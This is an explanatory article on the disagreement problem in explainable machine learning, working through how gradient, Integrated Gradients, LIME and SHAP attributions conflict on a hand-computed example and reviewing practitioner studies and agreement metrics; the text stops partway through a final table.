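# The disagreement problem in explainable AI: conflicting post hoc explanations

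## How explanation methods work and how their conflicts are measured

The disagreement problem in explainable AI is the conflict between different methods' explanations of the same prediction by the same machine-learning model. It arises with neural networks, large ensembles of decision trees and other models too complicated for a person to read directly. To find out why such a model rejected a loan application or rated a defendant high risk, developers run a separate method on the trained model. The method gives each *feature*, or input to the model, such as a person's age, a word in a text or a pixel in an image, a number called its *attribution*, which represents its contribution to that prediction. The explanation is *post hoc* because it is produced after training and leaves the model unchanged, and *local* because it covers a single prediction rather than the whole model.

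In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) relay a data scientist's account of a loan denial. One explanation showed bankruptcy as a top feature pushing the model towards denying the loan, while another showed it pushing the model towards approval. The data scientist was willing to trust the prediction based on the first explanation but not the second, though both explained the same decision by the same model.

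Krishna and colleagues gave the problem its name. They compared six widely used methods and, from interviews with data scientists, derived six metrics of how far two explanations agree. Both the methods and the metrics are easiest to follow on a model small enough to work out by hand:

f = 0.5x₁ + x₁x₂² + 4x₃ − x₃²

The input to explain is (2, 1, 3), where f = 1 + 2 + 12 − 9 = 6. Several of the methods also compare this input with a reference input, called a *baseline*, which here is (0, 0, 0), where f = 0. The term x₁x₂² is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of x₁ on the output depends on the value of x₂, and vice versa. The function is not from a published study, and all figures derived from it below were calculated for this text.

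### Four methods that use the gradient

The simplest of the six explanations is the gradient itself, or "vanilla gradient". It gives each feature a slope, which is how fast the output changes as that feature moves a little and the others stay fixed. At (2, 1, 3) the slopes are 0.5 + x₂² = 1.5 for x₁, 2x₁x₂ = 4 for x₂ and 4 − 2x₃ = −2 for x₃. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied this to image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They reasoned that close to a given image the network's score is roughly a linear function of the pixels, and that the function's weights show which pixels matter. Their maps keep only the absolute size of each slope, so comparing signs between methods requires the raw gradient. Slopes also depend on units. If age is recorded in months instead of years, its slope shrinks to a twelfth, although the model behaves as before.

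Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, which cancels the feature's units and gives (3, 4, −6) in the example. This product is exactly what each feature adds to the output if the model is linear, and an approximation otherwise. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The estimate can be badly off. The −6 for x₃ implies that setting x₃ to zero would raise the output by 6, but doing so lowers it by 3. Shrikumar and colleagues mainly criticise the method, because a unit inside a network can have a gradient of zero and still carry information. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, also point out that a feature whose value is 0 always scores 0. If black has the value 0, the method will never highlight a black ball on a white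 background, even when the classifier correctly spots the ball.

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues proposed, makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each and averages the gradients. They had noticed that an image classifier's gradients can change sharply between two images that look the same to a person, and they argued that a local average means more than the gradient at one exact point. The user has to choose the noise level and the number of copies. In the trials by Smilkov and colleagues, noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values gave a good balance, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the attributions in the worked example are (1.5 + σ², 4, −2). The user's choice of σ therefore affects whether x₁ or x₃ ranks higher by size of attribution. The attribution of x₁ is 2.5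 when σ = 1, which is larger in size than that of x₃, and 1.75 when σ = 0.5, which is smaller.

A flat stretch in the model defeats the gradient, and a little noise may not help. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a function of one feature that climbs from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1 and then stays level. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient assigns nothing to the only feature there is. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects slopes along the whole straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

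attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average slope along the line, and the factor in front is how far the feature moves from baseline to input. In the example, the point at fraction α of the way is (2α, α, 3α), and the slopes there are 0.5 + α², 4α² and 4 − 6α. Their averages over the line are 0.83, 1.33 and 1, and multiplying these by the distances 2, 1 and 3 gives (1.67, 1.33, 3). These sum to 6, the full difference in output between input and baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the sum equals this difference for any function that is smooth almost everywhere. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 steps.

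### Two methods that switch features off

All four gradient methods need a model with usable derivatives, which rules out tree ensembles. LIME and KernelSHAP need only the model's outputs.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME makes copies of an input with random subsets of its features switched off, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and runs the model on each copy. It gives closer copies more weight, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ is the "kernel width". It then fits a linear model, usually restricted to a handful of features, to the weighted results and uses the coefficients as the attributions.

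The kernel width σ is a free choice that affects the coefficients. Suppose that "off" means 0 in the example, that LIME uses all eight on-off combinations once, and that D is the Euclidean distance between on-off patterns. With σ = 1, the coefficients are (2.46, 1.46, 3). They approach (2, 1, 3) as σ grows and (3, 2, 3) as it shrinks. The latter are the drops in output when each feature is turned off alone. The x₃ coefficient stays at 3 because x₃ takes no part in the interaction. Only the credit for x₁x₂² changes, because no linear model can reproduce that term. For the same reason, the fitted linear model at σ = 1 returns 5.86 at the original input, where the original model returns 6.

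KernelSHAP belongs to the SHAP family (Shapley additive explanations), which borrows its rule from game theory. The Shapley value was devised to share out the winnings of a group among its members. Start with every feature absent and add them one at a time. Each feature gets the change in output that its arrival causes, averaged over all possible orders of arrival. Written with v(S) for the output when only the features in the set S are present, and d for the number of features, the rule is:

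attribution of feature i = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

In the example, x₃ adds 3 wherever it comes in the order. If x₁ comes before x₂, x₁ adds 1 and x₂ then adds 2. If x₂ comes first, x₂ adds nothing and x₁ then adds 3. Each case covers half of the orders, so x₁ averages 2, x₂ averages 1, and the SHAP attributions are (2, 1, 3).

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that a LIME-style regression gives exactly the Shapley values if it uses one particular set of weights. A combination with s of the d features on has the weight (d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)], where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of d. The weight is infinite when all features are on or all are off, which forces the fitted line to match the model in those two cases. With three features, every other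 combination has the weight 1/3. LIME's own weights are heuristic, and Lundberg and Lee point out that they do not generally produce the Shapley values.

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so KernelSHAP usually substitutes values from a set of background examples and averages the results. The number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature, so unless the model has few features, the method evaluates only a sample of them. Two runs on the same prediction can then give different explanations. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, treat this variation within one method as separate from disagreement between methods.

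### Why the third feature changes sign

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.5 | 4 | −2 | 3.5 |
| SmoothGrad (σ = 1) | 2.5 | 4 | −2 | 4.5 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 4 | −6 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.67 | 1.33 | 3 | 6 |
| LIME (σ = 1) | 2.46 | 1.46 | 3 | 6.92 |
| SHAP | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Three of the six methods give x₃ a negative attribution and three a positive one, the same kind of conflict as in the bankruptcy example, though all six are computed correctly. The x₃ part of the function, 4x₃ − x₃², rises from 0 to a peak of 4 at x₃ = 2, then falls to 3 at x₃ = 3. At the input, the slope is therefore −2, but the output is 3 higher than at x₃ = 0. The gradient, SmoothGrad and gradient times input give negative attributions because they use the slope at or around the input. The other three give positive ones because they compare the input with a state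 in which the feature is absent. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) build a general theory on differences of this kind in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*

Methods that use a baseline also have this problem, because their attributions depend on which baseline the user picks. If the baseline is moved from (0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 2), at the top of the curve, both Integrated Gradients and SHAP give x₃ an attribution of −1. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make the same point with the function x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). Integrated Gradients splits the credit evenly between the features when the baseline is (0, 0), but gives all of it to x₂ when the baseline is (1, 0). They list the usual baselines as all zeros, the population average, samples from the training data, or something suited to the type of input, such as a blurred copy of an image. For a loan applicant,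 the baseline determines whether the applicant is compared with a blank form, an average customer or somebody else.

Even with the same baseline, Integrated Gradients and SHAP divide credit for interactions differently. The term x₁x₂² contributes 2 to the output. SHAP splits that equally between the two features, while Integrated Gradients gives 0.67 to x₁ and 1.33 to x₂ because x₂ is squared. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with a larger difference, a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. At the input (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first feature, while the Shapley rule gives half to each. They call a preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

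### Six metrics of agreement

The metrics of Krishna and colleagues take two explanations, A and B, of the same prediction. Four of them look only at the *top-k features*, the k features whose attributions are largest in absolute size, and divide a count by k:

- **Feature agreement** = (number of features in the top k of both A and B) / k
- **Rank agreement** = (number of features in both top-k sets that also hold the same rank in A and B) / k
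- **Sign agreement** = (number of features in both top-k sets that also have the same sign in A and B) / k
- **Signed rank agreement** = (number of features in both top-k sets that have the same rank and the same sign) / k

The other two apply to any n features that the user selects, which may be all of them:

- **Rank correlation** is Spearman's coefficient, which without ties equals 1 − 6Σ(rank in A − rank in B)² / [n(n² − 1)]. It runs from −1, for opposite orders, to 1, for identical ones.
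- **Pairwise rank agreement** = (number of pairs of features that A and B put in the same order) / [n(n − 1)/2]

With k = 2, the gradient's top features are x₂ and x₃, and SHAP's are x₃ and x₁. They share only x₃, so feature agreement is 0.5. x₃ is second in the gradient's list and first in SHAP's, with opposite signs, so the other three top-k scores are all 0. Over all three features, the ranks differ by 1, 2 and 1, which gives a rank correlation of 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. Only one of the three feature pairs, x₁ and x₃, is in the same order in both rankings.

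| Metric | Gradient and SHAP | Gradient times input and SHAP | Integrated Gradients and SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement (k = 2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rank agreement (k = 2) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sign agreement (k = 2) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement (k = 2) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rank correlation (all three) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Pairwise rank agreement (all three) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |

The middle column shows why signs need a separate metric. Gradient times input and SHAP both rank x₃ first and have a moderate rank correlation of 0.5, but they disagree on whether x₃ raised or lowered the output.

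Integrated Gradients and SHAP score 1 on all six metrics, although their numbers differ, because the metrics ignore the sizes of attributions once the features are ranked. Sizes are hard to compare directly because methods can use different units. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), an experiment with SHAP and LIME, SHAP values are in units of probability and LIME coefficients are per standard deviation of the training data. The paper compares sizes only after dividing each attribution by the sum of their absolute values. The same step on the worked example gives shares of 33, 17 and 50 per cent for SHAP and 28, 22 and 50 per cent for Integrated Gradients, a modest difference that the six metrics do not capture. The metrics can also overstate disagreement, because when two features have almost equal attributions, a trivial change can swap their ranks and lower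 the scores as much as a real conflict would.

Rank agreement is particularly strict because a feature that moves from first place to second counts the same as one that drops to fifth. Krishna and colleagues also define a more lenient measure, *weighted rank agreement*. It gives each feature in both top-k sets a credit of 1 − |rank in A − rank in B|/k, then divides the sum of the credits by k. The gradient and SHAP score 0.25 on this measure, compared with 0 on rank agreement.

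### What chance alone gives

A score of 0.7 is hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated explanations would score. Suppose A and B each rank d features in a random order, with every order equally likely, and give each feature a random sign. Each feature in A's top k has a probability of k/d of being in B's top k, so the expected feature agreement is k/d. The probability that A and B put the same feature in a given place is 1/d, so the expected rank agreement is 1/d for any k. The table, again this text's own calculation, applies this to two datasets from the 2022 study with k = 5. COMPAS describes criminal defendants by 7 features, and German Credit describes loan applicants by 20.

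| Metric | Expected by chance | COMPAS (d = 7) | German Credit (d = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | k/d | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Rank agreement | 1/d | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Sign agreement | k/(2d) | 0.36 | 0.125 |
| Signed rank agreement | 1/(2d) | 0.07 | 0.025 |
| Weighted rank agreement | (2k² + 1)/(3kd) | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Rank correlation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

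Raw top-k scores from datasets with different numbers of features are not directly comparable. COMPAS has only seven features, so any two top-five lists share at least three, and feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6. Krishna and colleagues treat disagreement as non-trivial when fewer than 75 per cent of the features agree, or when rank correlation is under 0.5. Random top-five lists on COMPAS average 0.71 feature agreement, just below the 75 per cent threshold, and two random lists share four or more features 52 per cent of the time. Rank agreement, by contrast, can look poor even when it is well above chance. A score of 0.3 is twice the chance level for seven features and six times the chance level for twenty.

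Later work has begun to correct for chance agreement. Hwang and colleagues compare their scores with those of randomised reference models. One model divides a fixed total of attribution at random among the features, and another scrambles a shared ranking to a chosen degree. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), which compares feature rankings across several models, uses Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The same kind of rescaling, (score − chance)/(1 − chance), turns a feature agreement of 0.8 into 0.3 on COMPAS and 0.73 on German Credit.

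## What practitioners and experiments showed about conflicting explanations

Researchers were measuring conflicts between explanation methods before the problem had a name. Some had begun to judge a new method by whether it ranked the words of a text in much the same order as an established one. They took agreement as a sign of *faithfulness*, meaning that the new method accurately reflected what the model does. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) checked whether the established methods agree with one another well enough to serve as a standard.

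Neely and colleagues trained two kinds of text classifier on five datasets. One was a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word in both directions, and the other was DistilBERT, a small transformer. Two datasets contained film reviews to sort into positive and negative. The other three contained pairs of texts, for tasks such as judging whether one sentence contradicts the other. On 500 examples from each dataset, they ran LIME, Integrated Gradients, two SHAP variants for neural networks, and DeepLIFT, which traces how far each unit in a network departs from its state on a reference input.

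They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It runs from −1 to 1. The average was 0.27, which means that two methods ordered about 63 per cent of word pairs the same way, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The average was 0.43 (71 per cent of pairs) for the BiLSTM and 0.11 (55 per cent) for DistilBERT. On one set of film reviews, τ between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT was 0.87 for the BiLSTM and 0.05 for DistilBERT. The methods and the reviews were the same, so the amount of conflict depends heavily on the model.

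Neely and colleagues argued that a ranking captures only a small part of a model's behaviour and that several different rankings may be equally faithful. For example, if two words together create a contradiction, it is unclear which of them should rank higher. They advised against judging a method by its agreement with other methods unless the true ranking is known.

### What data scientists count as a conflict

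Krishna and colleagues combined interviews, measurements and a survey in a study that appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in a revised journal version in 2024. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies for half an hour each. All 25 used methods such as LIME, SHAP and gradients in their daily work, and 16 had more than two years' experience with them.

Of the 25, 22 (88 per cent) said they almost always run several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84 per cent) said they often run into conflicts. They also described what they would call a conflict:

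| Difference between two explanations | Interviewees who count it as a conflict |
|---|---|
| Different top features | 21 (84%) |
| Different signs among the top features | 19 (76%) |
| Different order among the top features | 18 (72%) |
| Different relative order of particular features of interest | 16 (64%) |

The interviewees typically look at the top five to ten features. The last row covers questions such as whether salary matters more than credit score in a loan approval. Hardly any interviewees compare the attribution values themselves. Of the 25, 24 said that values from different methods are not directly comparable, so the six metrics leave out the size of the attributions.

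Later papers have sometimes overstated the evidence behind the 84 per cent figure. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), a position paper, attributes it to "a large practitioner study". The figure represents 21 people from one country and two industries, all of whom already used explanation tools. Even for a random sample of 25, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 65 to 94 per cent. The figure also measures how many people have met conflicts, so it does not show what share of predictions produces them.

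### How often the methods conflict

To measure disagreement, Krishna and colleagues applied their six methods to four datasets. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees on COMPAS and German Credit, the tables of defendants and loan applicants. For text, they trained an LSTM, a network that reads word by word, to sort AG News sentences by topic. For images, they used ResNet-18, a standard classifier pretrained on ImageNet, and explained its predictions for 1,449 photographs. Only LIME and KernelSHAP could explain the two tree-based models. For the methods that rely on sampling, the researchers used enough samples that adding more made no significant difference, so random variation between runs probably explains little of the conflict they found.

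For the COMPAS neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on multiple defendants. The 2022 preprint gives 10 of 15. The criterion is lenient in both counts, because a pair is included even if its correlation was negative for only a few of the more than a thousand defendants in the test set.

On average, Gradient and SmoothGrad agreed strongly with each other on every metric, and so did gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, while methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. This split matches the formulas, since only gradient times input and Integrated Gradients multiply slopes by another quantity. The same split appeared with logistic regression, which is simple enough to read directly, so conflicts do not require a complicated model. Complexity may make them worse, however. Explanations of the neural network conflicted at least as much as those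 of the logistic regression, and the gap that Neely and colleagues found between DistilBERT and the BiLSTM is consistent with this.

It is less clear whether more features mean more conflict. Top-k agreement scores were lower on German Credit, which has 20 features, than on COMPAS, which has 7. Krishna and colleagues suggest this may be because more features allow more possible rankings, which fits the lower chance levels on German Credit. In the journal version, they added datasets with 54 and 128 features and compared all four datasets on rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, whose chance levels do not depend on the number of features. They saw no drastic change between 7 and 128 features, except that LIME and KernelSHAP had a substantially lower rank correlation with the other methods on the largest dataset.

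On AG News, the researchers compared the top 11 words, a quarter of the average text. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, so typically no more than one of the 11 words held the same place in both lists. Two random rankings of a 44-word text would score about 0.02 on average. Feature agreement was higher for some pairs. For example, gradient and gradient times input shared 61 per cent of their top words.

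Agreement between methods on images ranged from very high to very low. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole segments of each photograph, had a rank correlation of 0.90 and shared 95 per cent of their top segments. The gradient methods scored individual pixels, and the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, no better than chance. Krishna and colleagues infer that disagreement may depend on how finely an image is divided. That is plausible, but they did not score any pair of methods at both levels, so the difference could also come from the methods. People also do not read heat maps pixel by pixel, and two maps may highlight the same object while ranking its pixels quite differently.

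All these scores measure how much explanations conflict with one another. Because none tests an explanation against the model, they can't show which method, if any, misled its user.

### How people choose between conflicting explanations

The survey's 25 participants were 13 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers and 12 data scientists and engineers from three companies. Each participant saw five screens. Each screen showed two bar charts of the seven COMPAS features for the same defendant, made by two named methods. Participants were asked to assume that the model had correctly rated the defendant high risk. They said how much the two charts agreed. Unless they answered "completely agree", they then chose which explanation they would rely on or answered "it depends".

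Participants judged that the charts mostly disagreed in 50 per cent of answers and completely disagreed in another 18 per cent. These figures do not show how often people would see conflicts in practice, because Krishna and colleagues selected the examples and describe the selection inconsistently. According to the main text of the journal version, they chose examples with high disagreement, in which case the 68 per cent mostly reflects the selection. According to the appendix, they chose the defendant with the highest rank correlation for each pair of methods, which would favour agreement. In that case, people saw conflict even in the examples where the two rankings were most alike.

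Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 per cent of the conflicts that involved it, and gradient times input in 7.0 per cent of its conflicts. They answered "it depends" 38 per cent of the time, so each of the two methods on a screen was chosen 31 per cent of the time on average. KernelSHAP was chosen more than twice as often as that.

Much of that lead seems to come from reputation. The most common reason for choosing KernelSHAP was that SHAP is better for tabular data, which accounted for 36 per cent of the reasons given, and familiarity accounted for another 25 per cent. Neither reason depends on the charts participants saw. An introductory page may also have influenced some answers. It described Integrated Gradients as a modification of the gradient that satisfies two axioms, and one participant then preferred that method as more rigorous "based on the paper and axioms". Clinicians in *Which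 explanations do clinicians prefer?* also favoured SHAP, generally rating it more understandable and actionable than two other methods. These preferences don't establish whether SHAP is more faithful.

Across all six methods, the participants' reasons fell into three main groups:

| Reason for the choice | All | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method has better theory or is more recent | 33% | 25% | 42% |
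| The explanation matches intuition | 32% | 40% | 26% |
| LIME and SHAP suit tabular data | 23% | 7.5% | 26% |

The last row does not add up. Weighting the two groups to match the totals in the first two rows gives a third total of 16 to 18 per cent, not 23.

Choosing by intuition is the riskiest of the three. People use explanations partly to check whether a model relies on something it should not, and an explanation that reveals this may well look wrong. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and saw this as a possible sign of bias in the data. Someone who expected prior convictions to matter most could have dismissed the same chart as implausible and kept a biased model.

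Participants who answered "it depends" wanted more information, would have asked an expert in the field, would have combined the two explanations, or did not know. One said the choice depended on whether the aim was to compare the defendant with some baseline or to understand the model's behaviour close to the input. The same difference flips the sign of x₃ in the worked example, and it suggests that some conflicts disappear once the user decides which question the explanation should answer.

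At the end of the survey, participants described their own work. Five had never used explanation methods and one declined to answer, which left 19. Of these, 14 (74 per cent) said they encountered conflicts, and three of the other five said they had not really paid attention to the issue. Seven of the 14 said they resolved conflicts with personal rules, such as choosing a favourite method or the one with the best-documented software. Five had no way of resolving them, and two would use another measure, such as a test of faithfulness.

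The preprint reports that in 86 per cent of these answers, practitioners used "arbitrary heuristics" or did not know what to do. That is 12 of 14 people, and for a random sample of that size the 95 per cent confidence interval would be roughly 60 to 96 per cent. "Arbitrary" is a harsh word for some of the rules, which included preferring methods with a firmer theoretical basis and following results in research papers. The abstract of the journal version replaces the word with "ad hoc" and says only that practitioners often rely on such rules.

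Twelve people took part in both the interviews and the survey, which together represent 38 people. Every interviewee worked for a company, so these twelve are presumably the survey's entire industry group. The survey therefore offers little independent confirmation of what the interviewees said. Together, the interviews and survey provide good evidence that some experienced users encounter conflicting explanations and have no settled way of handling them, but the sample is too small and narrow to show how common this is across the profession.

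### When the person deciding is not a data scientist

Data scientists mostly use explanations to examine a model. People who see them while making a decision about a patient or a customer may react differently. According to the 2024 review *Why do explanations fail?*, several user studies found that conflicting explanations confused people and lowered their trust. Some people then rejected the system or picked an explanation on questionable grounds.

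Intensive-care staff in a more recent study were less troubled by conflicting explanations. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australia about a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. The researchers showed them two cases built from real hospital data. Each case had a correct alert and two lists of the three main factors behind it, produced by different explanation methods. In the first case, the vital sign that had triggered the alert was at the top of one list and missing from the other. In the second, both lists included it but ranked it differently.

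The clinicians did not see these conflicts as a major concern as long as the alert was accurate. Six of the 14 said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and three said different explanations can lead to the same clinical decision. Twelve treated an explanation as a prompt to review the patient and weighed it alongside everything else they knew. A senior nurse would have taken an alert seriously even with a poor explanation, because finding the cause was the staff's job anyway. Intuition also mattered, as 12 of the 14 linked their trust to whether the tool's output fitted their own reasoning. These counts include only people who raised each point in an open conversation, so others may have agreed without saying so.

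Clinicians might have good reasons to care less than data scientists about conflicting explanations. They can examine the patient, and both explanations may lead them to check the same patient anyway. Someone deciding whether a loan model is fit for use has no equivalent check on an individual attribution. But the clinicians also had an easier task than on a ward, because every alert in the study was correct. Rahman and colleagues therefore could not observe whether conflicting explanations help staff spot a false alarm, or whether staff would overlook the warning. None of the participants had used this kind of AI-driven tool before, and they were responding to an on-screen prototype.

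An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) did include wrong advice, although the conflict was between two parts of an AI's advice and not between explanation methods. The AI assessed a vehicle's price once from an image and once from its specifications. Participants followed the advice more often when the two assessments agreed. When the assessments conflicted, showing them separately had no effect on participants' decisions, even though the conflict could have helped participants identify the AI's errors.

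One possible reason is that the interface displayed the conflict without explaining what it meant. Another is that the image-based assessment tended to rate prices as appropriate, so participants may not have given much weight to its disagreement with the other assessment. Showing each model's attributions alongside a simple signal of disagreement would not necessarily help. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites an earlier study in which adding them could make people rely on the AI too much.

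## The view that conflicts can be explained and reduced

In the worked example, methods disagreed about the sign of x₃ because they measured different things. Han and colleagues generalise this point by showing that eight popular methods all fit a linear model to the complex one, and differ only in the inputs they use for the fit and the kind of error they minimise. On this view, conflicting explanations are often correct answers to different questions, and users who know which question they are asking can choose a method accordingly.

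### One procedure with different settings

Each method takes the input x₀, makes variants of it by applying random changes ξ, and picks the linear model g with the smallest average error:

g* = the g that minimises E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)]

Here f is the complex model, E is the average over the random changes, and ℓ is the loss function, which measures the gap between f and g on one variant. The weights of g* are the attributions. Han and colleagues call the distribution of variants the neighbourhood.

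Two of the eight methods are new here. Occlusion records how much the output drops when each feature is turned off alone. C-LIME is a version of LIME that adds noise to features instead of turning them off. The table assumes a baseline of zero.

| Method | Neighbourhood | What the loss compares |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Input plus noise that shrinks to nothing | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus normally distributed noise | Slopes |
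| C-LIME | Input plus normally distributed noise | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | Input multiplied by a number that approaches 1 | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | Input multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | On-off copies, with more weight on closer ones | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | On-off copies, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Copies with one feature off | Changes in output |

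The table explains why Krishna and colleagues found strong agreement between Gradient and SmoothGrad. The gradient is SmoothGrad with zero noise, and gradient times input is related to Integrated Gradients in a similar way.

Some methods, including DeepLIFT, do not fit the framework. DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function, so it cannot be approximating that function.

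### Why no method is best everywhere

Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the lowest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve across all possible inputs. However accurate an explanation is in its own neighbourhood, the same input has another neighbourhood where the explanation's worst error is at least d.

The proof constructs that neighbourhood from all the points on the straight line from x₀ to the input where the explanation is most wrong. The neighbourhood includes that input, where the error is at least d because no linear model has a worst-case error below d.

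The x₃ part of the worked example, 4x₃ − x₃², illustrates the theorem. If x₃ can range from 0 to 4, the best straight-line approximation is flat at a height of 2 and is off by at most 2, so d = 2. The gradient at x₃ = 3 corresponds to the line 9 − 2x₃, which is accurate near 3 but off by 9 at x₃ = 0. SHAP and Integrated Gradients correspond to the line with slope 1 through the baseline and the input, which is exact at both points but off by 4 at x₃ = 4.

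The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The neighbourhood where a method does badly may contain only inputs that never occur in practice, so one method could still be best in every neighbourhood that matters to a particular user. The theorem also rules nothing out when the complex model is linear, because d is then zero.

### Conflict over a linear model

Methods can disagree even about a linear model. For f = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 5), the gradient gives (3, 1), while SHAP with a zero baseline gives (3, 5), so the two methods rank the features in opposite orders.

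Han and colleagues use such cases to test what they call model recovery. If the complex model is linear, an explanation should return its weights. The gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass. The other five return each weight multiplied by the feature's value, because their linear model takes the on-off switch or the multiplier as input instead of the feature's actual value. For example, switching x₂ on adds 5, so x₂ gets 5. If the actual values were the inputs, gradient times input would become the plain gradient, and Integrated Gradients would no longer multiply by the input.

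Even with that correction, methods that only switch features on and off can miss what a model does between the two states. For example, sin(πx) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so these methods give x an attribution of 0, although the function rises to 1 in between.

It is debatable whether failing the recovery test counts against a method. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, a 2024 paper, argues that gradients are not a suitable standard for methods that divide the output among the features. In the linear example, (3, 1) is the change in output per unit of each feature, and (3, 5) is each feature's contribution to the total of 8. The recovery test favours the first answer, which an applicant would need to find out which change would raise a score most per unit. An applicant who wants to know what the score consists of needs the second.

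### Choosing a method

Han and colleagues also tested whether the best method depends on the neighbourhood. They used World Health Organization data on life expectancy, with 20 features, and data on home-equity credit applications, with 24. For 100 predictions at a time, they changed the features that a method ranked lowest and measured how much the output changed. A smaller change meant the method had done better at identifying unimportant features.

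LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best when features were set to zero. The gradient and SmoothGrad did best when random noise was added instead. Tests that changed the top-ranked features gave consistent results. A faithfulness test of this kind therefore isn't neutral, because the designer's choice of how to change the features partly determines which methods do best.

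Their advice is to start from the type of data:

| Type of feature | Example | Suitable methods |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Income | Gradient, SmoothGrad, C-LIME, or the corrected versions of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input |
| Binary | Whether a word is present | LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion |
| Several separate values | Number of children | None of the eight; design a new method within the framework |

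The advice for continuous columns contradicts the practitioners who chose KernelSHAP because they considered it better for tabular data. The advice is also hard to apply to a table like COMPAS, which has both continuous columns, such as age, and categorical ones, such as race. It leaves few options for tree ensembles, because C-LIME is the only method listed for continuous data that needs only the model's outputs.

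### Splitting the data until methods agree

Choosing an explanation method to suit the question leaves the conflicts between methods in place. In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) try to eliminate them. They study methods that remove features, and trace the conflicts between these methods to feature interactions and dependence between features.

Dependence matters because a method has to put something in place of an absent feature. *Marginal averaging* fills it with values from the whole dataset, whatever the other features are. *Conditional averaging* uses only values that occur together with the features that are present. For a set S of present features:

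- marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]
- conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Suppose a model uses height and weight, and only a height of 150 cm is present. Marginal averaging combines that height with everyone's weight, so it may run the model on unrealistic people. Conditional averaging uses the weights of people who are about that tall, but it can credit a feature with the effect of another feature that tends to vary with it. The two methods give the same result if the features are independent.

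Herbinger and colleagues illustrate both sources of conflict with the function f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄. X₁ is normally distributed around 0, X₂ and X₃ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and X₄ is normally distributed around X₃. The figures below come from applying their definitions to (2, 1, 1, 2), an input chosen for this text.

The interaction 3X₁X₂ contributes 6 to the output. With marginal averaging, a method that adds X₁ first, while every other feature is absent, gives X₁ none of this 6 because the positive and negative values of X₂ cancel out. A method that adds X₁ last gives it all 6, and SHAP gives it half. If the data are split on X₂, the function in the region where X₂ = 1 becomes 3X₁ + X₃ + 2X₄. This function has no interaction, so all three methods give X₁ 6.

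For X₄, the conflict is between the two kinds of averaging. When X₄ is added first, marginal averaging gives it 2 × 2 = 4, and conditional averaging adds 0.96 to that, the expected value of X₃ when X₄ is 2. Splitting on X₃ removes the difference, because X₄ then carries no information about X₃.

| Attribution | All data | After the split |
|---|---|---|
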